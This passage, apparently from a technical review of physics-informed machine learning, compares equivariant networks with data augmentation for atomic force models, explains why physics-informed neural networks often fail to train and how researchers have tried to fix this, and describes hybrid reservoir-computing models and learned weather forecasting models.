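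Networks trained with augmentation can still predict forces poorly. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) compares augmentation with a training objective that rewards a transformer for equivariance in its internal representation. With limited data, the average force error was 600 meV/Å with augmentation and 255 meV/Å with the new objective. The energy errors were 120 and 58 meV per atom, respectively, but were about equal when the networks trained on millions of molecules.

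Cormorant is a counterexample to the premise about training. Each layer multiplies activations together, so after four layers the prediction is a sixteenth-degree polynomial in the weights, and a small change in the weights can change the prediction enormously. In some runs the training error rose above a million and never came back down, while in others the higher-order parts of the network stopped contributing. Anderson and colleagues got reliable results only by choosing the starting weights carefully and using no more than four layers.

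Later designs are more stable and need less computation, but Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant networks still tend to need careful tuning and to run slowly on hardware built for large matrix multiplications. The developers of AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure program that Google DeepMind released in 2024, left out built-in rotational symmetry because they found it unnecessary and wanted a simpler design. However, plain transformers, which have no built-in symmetry, can also be difficult to train. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, stopped using them to predict forces because training became unstable as the models grew.

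### More data and more computing power

Many researchers expected the advantage of built-in symmetry to disappear with scale. They often cite "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. *ADAPT* (2025) cites it in support of a force model that learns rotations and translations from transformed copies of its training data. The model's accuracy hardly changes when the input rotates.

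Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite trend. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and measured how the error fell as the computation *C* grew. In each case it fell roughly as *C* to the power −γ:

| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
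| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order spherical tensors | 0.403 | 60% |

If these trends continue, the gap will keep widening. Augmentation didn't change the plain network's exponent. But symmetry may not explain the whole difference, because the four designs differ in other ways too. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers four atoms at a time. The largest models also had to fit on a single graphics processor.

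For rigid objects, Brehmer and colleagues found that the equivariant transformer's error stayed at about half the plain transformer's for every amount of computation they tried. By their fitted curve, the plain transformer would need about 13 times the computation to halve its error. However, they counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ in actual training time by as much as a factor of ten, so slow software could cancel most of the gain.

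The best evidence on the other side comes from Bigi and colleagues, whose model, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry. They compared it with leading equivariant models, including eSEN, which improved most steeply in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, where 1 is a perfect score, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925. PET's error on a measure of heat-carrying vibrations was 0.119, against 0.125 for the equivariant model NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN. On a separate set of molecular data, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five.

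PET was trained for three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, although Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was similar because each pass required less. For the materials benchmark, they averaged PET's predictions over a set of rotations, which significantly affected only the predicted positions of atoms.

Small violations of symmetry can still change the outcome of a simulation. In one common crystal form of titanium, the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, but the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. A simulation with an equivariant model stays in that arrangement indefinitely, while PET's slight errors push the atoms into a different, stable one. That may be useful to someone looking for stable materials, but not to someone studying the original crystal. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to adjust 256,963 crystal structures, only 70% kept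 their original symmetry under a strict test, and 88% did under a looser one.

PET shows that a well-designed network can learn rotations from large datasets without losing accuracy. This does not refute the scaling study, whose plain network was much simpler. Even PET has some symmetries built in. For example, its output does not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. Thirty atoms can be listed in about 10³² orders, far too many to learn from reordered copies.

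Researchers continue to develop equivariant force models, such as *BranchIP* (2026). Lippmann and Hamprecht advise against any general rule. They note that in some comparisons, networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased, while augmentation gave better accuracy on small datasets, the reverse of the usual expectation.

Another way to handle the scarce data that concerned DARPA is now to train a model first on a larger dataset from a related problem. Bigi and colleagues trained PET on a very large materials dataset and then adapted it to a smaller, more varied one. The adaptation took less than a twentieth of the passes needed to train from scratch, and the error was half that of a model trained on the smaller dataset alone. This works only if someone has already assembled the large dataset, as chemists have by running millions of quantum-mechanical calculations.

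## Adding physics as a training penalty or as an imperfect simulation

Rotational symmetry is unusually easy to build into a network's design. The equations of fluid flow are harder to build in because they relate the speed and pressure at each point to how both change nearby, and no general design guarantees that every output will satisfy them. Researchers therefore also use physical knowledge in less strict ways. They can penalize a network during training for violating a known equation, or keep an existing, imperfect simulation and train a component to correct its errors.

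### Penalizing a network for violating an equation

A physics-informed neural network is an ordinary network whose training includes such a penalty. Suppose an engineer wants to know the steady temperature *u*(*x*) along a metal rod of length 1, with heaters and coolers alternating along it. In suitable units, the temperature obeys

*u*″(*x*) = −*k*² sin(*kx*)

where *u*″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope of the temperature changes, and *k* sets how closely the heaters and coolers alternate. The engineer also fixes the temperature at the two ends, at 0 and sin *k*. These are the boundary conditions. The exact solution is *u* = sin(*kx*), which makes it easy to check a network's answer.

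The network *f*(*x*, *w*) takes a position and returns a temperature. Training adjusts the weights *w* to minimize

loss = data error + μ × equation error

- The data error is the average of *f*(0)² and (*f*(1) − sin *k*)², the squared errors at the two ends.
- The equation error is the average of (*f*″(*x*) + *k*² sin(*kx*))² over many points along the rod.
- μ sets how much the equation counts relative to the data.

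A computer can calculate *f*″ exactly, with the same technique it uses to train networks. The equation error needs no measurements, since the points are positions chosen at random. If the engineer has a few thermometer readings from the middle of the rod, they go into the data error. The law holds only approximately, and only if training succeeds, whereas the symmetry in Cormorant holds whatever the weights are.

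The method is older than PAI. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis named it and gave it its modern form in work they circulated in 2017 and published in full in 2019. They revived an idea from the 1990s, when Psichogios and Ungar (1992) and Lagaris and colleagues (1998) combined neural networks with known equations.

### Why training often fails

PAI funded research into a serious weakness of the method. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Teng and Perdikaris, 2020) found that training often produces a function that satisfies the equation but does not satisfy the boundary conditions. In the rod example, adding *a* + *bx* to the solution does not change the equation error, because the second derivative of a straight line is zero. The equation therefore has infinitely many solutions, and only the data at the two ends determine which one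 is right.

Those data have very little influence on training. Suppose *k* is 10 and the network's answer is wrong by a ripple of height 0.01 that rises and falls as quickly as the true solution. The ripple adds at most 0.0001 to the squared data error. But taking the second derivative multiplies the ripple's height by *k*², or 100, so it adds as much as 1 to the squared equation error at a point, 10,000 times more.

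Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Wang and colleagues derived upper bounds on the gradients of the two terms near the solution, and the bound for the equation term is larger by a factor of order *k*⁴. An upper bound only limits how large a gradient can be, but they also measured the gradients in trained networks and found the same imbalance, growing with *k*.

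Larger steps do not help, because plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. In a test with a wave equation, the equation term had curvatures of up to about 100,000, which would limit the step size to about 0.00002. With steps that small, the boundary error falls very slowly.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep resetting the relative weight of the terms during training. They fix the weight of the equation error at 1 and put an adjustable weight λ on the data error, which is equivalent because only the ratio matters:

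1. Every ten steps, calculate the gradient of each term separately.
2. Divide the largest entry in the equation gradient by the average entry in the data gradient, ignoring signs.
3. Move λ nine-tenths of the way to this ratio, and continue training.

If the largest entry is 50 and the average is 0.5, the ratio is 100, and λ rises from 1 to 90.1. Each kind of data, such as boundary or starting conditions, has its own λ. Wang and colleagues also designed a network that feeds two transformed copies of the input into every layer. In one test, it reduced the largest curvature by a factor of about three.

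They tried both changes on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves such as sound in a room, and on the Klein-Gordon equation, here a nonlinear wave that changes over time. They chose the exact solutions in advance. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the solution, for networks with five layers of 50 units:

| Method | Helmholtz error | Klein-Gordon error | Klein-Gordon training time |
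|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% | 17.9% | 200 seconds |
| Weights reset during training | 0.74% | 1.06% | 200 seconds |
| New network design | 1.97% | 1.97% | 760 seconds |
| Both changes | 0.25% | 0.28% | 1,040 seconds |

Together, the changes reduced the error by factors of 55 and 64. Resetting the weights alone reduced it by factors of 19 and 17, and added no measurable training time.

Neither change was enough for a classic problem in fluid dynamics, flow in a square box whose lid slides sideways. A network that predicted velocity and pressure directly failed with every version of the method. Wang and colleagues then had the network predict a stream function ψ instead, and calculated the horizontal velocity as ∂ψ/∂*y* and the vertical velocity as −∂ψ/∂*x*. Velocities calculated this way conserve the fluid's volume exactly, so the loss needs no penalty for that law. The original training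 method still failed, but the three improved versions worked, the best with an error of 3%. This supports DARPA's preference for building physics in from the outset, since the network succeeded only after one of the laws was built into its design instead of being enforced by a penalty.

### How far the problem is solved

Researchers were still publishing remedies for the same failure in 2026. One difficulty is that the gradients can differ in direction as well as size, so a step that reduces one error can increase another. *ConFIG* (Liu, Chu and Thuerey, 2024) uses a step in a direction that reduces every error. With two terms, it takes the part of each gradient perpendicular to the other, scales the two parts to the same length and adds them. *ConFIG* reported better accuracy than the methods it was compared with, and noted that there was no consensus on how best to set the weights.

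Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint*, attribute the conflict to the shape of the loss. All the functions sin(*kx*) + *a* + *bx* have zero equation error, so they form the floor of a valley. Training quickly drops into the valley at an arbitrary point, then has to follow the floor to the right values of *a* and *b*. The valley is curved and steep-sided, so the two gradients often oppose each other. In two of their test problems, the two gradients in standard physics-informed networks were less than 90 degrees apart in only 1% to 7% of training steps.

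Their remedy adds a constant to the network's output and directly calculates the constant's best value at each step. In the rod example, this would determine *a* but not *b*. They also leave out the equation error at first so that the network can fit the boundary before it enters the valley.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on four steady-state problems with three network designs, and it was the most accurate in ten of the twelve combinations. With a plain network, the error fell from 0.75% to 0.12% on a heat problem and from 2.2% to 0.016% on a Helmholtz problem. But the constant makes no difference when the equation and the boundary conditions involve only derivatives of the solution, and they left time-dependent equations to future work. So there are now good remedies for particular classes of equation, but no general one.

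### Comparison with standard solvers

A standard solver divides space into a grid or mesh and solves the equations on it directly. For a problem as small as the Klein-Gordon test, this takes well under a second on a laptop, while the most accurate network took 17 minutes. Wang and colleagues used a standard solver to calculate the correct answer for the flow in the box.

Grossmann and colleagues compared the two approaches systematically in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks Beat the Finite Element Method?* (2023). When they considered solution time and accuracy together, the networks did not outperform the finite element method, a standard solver, on any equation they tested, though some networks were quicker to evaluate once trained. Luo and colleagues expect well-trained networks to replace traditional methods in some slow engineering calculations, but their experiments compare physics-informed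 networks only with each other.

Physics-informed networks are more promising when part of the problem is unknown. Standard solvers need complete boundary conditions and known coefficients, so an engineer with only scattered measurements must run the solver repeatedly to find values that fit. A physics-informed network can fit the measurements and estimate the unknown values in one training run. Perdikaris and others have used one to estimate blood pressure in arteries from MRI measurements of blood flow. This use is closer to DARPA's original concern, sparse and noisy data, than solving a fully specified equation.

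### Correcting an imperfect simulation

Forecasters often have a roughly correct simulation and a record of what happened, and a hybrid model uses both. Hybrid models are hardest to build for chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, in which small errors grow exponentially. Researchers measure how far ahead a forecast of such a system reaches in Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time and about 22,000 in ten.

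Pathak, Wikner and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes*, used a cheap form of machine learning called reservoir computing. A reservoir is a network of hundreds or thousands of units with random connections that never change. At each time step it receives the current state of the system, *u*, and updates its own state, *r*:

new *r* = tanh(*A r* + *B u*)

*A* and *B* are fixed random matrices, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Because *r* depends on its own previous value, it holds a record of the recent past. Training adjusts only the output matrix *W*, which turns *r* into a prediction of the next *u*. A computer can find *W* directly by linear regression, without thousands of small adjustments. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

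The hybrid adds the simulation's own prediction, *S*(*u*), to the regression:

next *u* ≈ *W* [ *r* , *S*(*u*) ]

The regression determines how much to rely on the simulation and how much on the reservoir for each variable. In this version, half of the reservoir's units also received the simulation's prediction.

Pathak and colleagues tested the hybrid on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. Their simulation used the same equations with one coefficient 5% too high. In one trial, the hybrid forecast stayed accurate for about 12 Lyapunov times. A hybrid with a 50-unit reservoir did about as well as a 500-unit reservoir without the simulation.

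They also used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves along a line. With a 10% error in one term of the simulation and a reservoir of 500 units, the simulation and the reservoir each failed within a fraction of a Lyapunov time, while the hybrid lasted about four Lyapunov times.

Both tests were fairly easy in one respect, because the simulation had the right form and the faulty term was proportional to the state or to one of its derivatives. A regression corrects this kind of error most easily. A real simulation may leave out a process altogether.

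### Larger systems

In *Combining Machine Learning with Knowledge-Based Modeling for Scalable Forecasting and Subgrid-Scale Closure*, Wikner, Pathak and colleagues (2020) dealt with this objection and the difficulty of modeling large systems. A reservoir needs many more units than the system has variables, but on their computers the regression became impossible at about 20,000 units. A global weather model has about a billion variables.

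They divided the system into regions and gave each region its own small reservoir, which also received the state of a strip on either side of the region. This works because an influence can travel only a short distance in one time step. The simulation still covered the whole system. Accuracy hardly changed when they enlarged the system and added reservoirs in proportion.

The hybrid also needed far less data. With a training record of only 22.5 Lyapunov times from the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, forecasts stayed accurate for:

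| Method | Lyapunov times |
|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 0.48 |
| Reservoirs alone | 0.44 |
| Hybrid with 16 reservoirs | 3.35 |

A single reservoir without the simulation needed 150 times as much data to match the hybrid. These tests used half the error limit of the 2018 tests, so the forecast times are not directly comparable. Wikner and colleagues also tested a simulation with the error in the equation's nonlinear term and got similar results.

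To test a simulation with a missing process, they used a toy model of the atmosphere devised by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model has large, slow waves and small, fast ones around a circle of latitude, and their simulation left out the small ones. The hybrid's forecasts stayed accurate more than three times as long as the simulation's, even when the hybrid had data from only one in eight grid points. The reservoirs alone did much worse as the grid became coarser.

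This was probably PAI work. Wikner and colleagues thank DARPA for a contract under DARPA-PA-18-01, the Disruptioneering announcement that covered PAI but could also cover other programs. They give the award number as HR111890044, which is probably missing two zeros after the letters. With those zeros, it is only ten higher than the number of Wang and colleagues' PAI award. The 2018 paper cannot be a PAI result, because it appeared four months before the call for proposals.

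Troy Arcomano, a co-author, led the application to real weather. In 2020, Arcomano and colleagues first built a global model from reservoirs alone. Outside the tropics, its forecasts for the first three days were better than assuming either average weather for the date or no change. They also compared it with SPEEDY, a simplified physical simulation of the atmosphere. According to *Improving atmospheric forecasts with machine learning* (Wheeling, 2020), the learned model was better for temperature in the tropics and for humidity near the ground, while SPEEDY was better for wind more than a day ahead.

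They then combined the two in *A Hybrid Approach to Atmospheric Modeling that Combines Machine Learning*. The hybrid was more accurate than SPEEDY for the first seven or eight days on most variables, and more accurate than a model that used only machine learning. It also beat a version that used a plain linear regression instead of the reservoirs, so the reservoirs did more than remove a steady bias. SPEEDY is easy to beat, though. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) notes that researchers developed it for low-resolution academic work, not for daily forecasting, but still uses it as the physical component.

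### Learned and hybrid weather models

The strongest challenge to PAI's hypothesis has come from weather forecasting, where models without physical equations now compete with the best simulations. One of these is GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on about 40 years of global weather records. In *Nature* in 2025, Price and colleagues compared it with the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of physical simulations from slightly different starting points. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time.

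Bodnar and colleagues trained Microsoft's Aurora, also described in *Nature* in 2025, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. They then adapted it to predict air quality, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks, and it outperformed operational forecasts of all three with far less computation.

The best-known hybrid is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024. It solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Its developers trained the networks and the simulation together, whereas Wikner and colleagues corrected a finished simulation. NeuralGCM's forecasts were about as accurate as those of leading learned models up to ten days ahead, and about as accurate as the European ensemble's up to 15 days ahead. It could also simulate decades of climate when given sea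 temperatures, but it did not extrapolate reliably to a much warmer climate.

These results show that a forecasting model can be among the best for ordinary weather without physical equations in its design. DARPA's expectation that physics would have to be built in from the start was therefore wrong for this problem, at least in its strong form. The results can't be used to rank GenCast against NeuralGCM, because the tests used different targets and resolutions.

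Physics still enters through the training data. GenCast's 40 years of training records are a reanalysis, which forecasters produce by running a physical simulation of past weather and continually correcting it with observations. The simulation fills in the wind, temperature and humidity wherever nobody measured them. Researchers also use learned models to guide physical simulations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) cites a method that steers a simulation's large-scale features towards a learned forecast.

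Physical models also keep an advantage in conditions that are rare or absent in the historical record. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European Centre's physical model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading learned models, including DeepMind's GraphCast. DARPA was concerned with similar problems, where data are sparse and an adversary may do something new. Wikner and colleagues' forecasts from a very short record are more relevant to those problems than GenCast's success, although they involved a one-dimensional equation and a simulation that was wrong in only one term.
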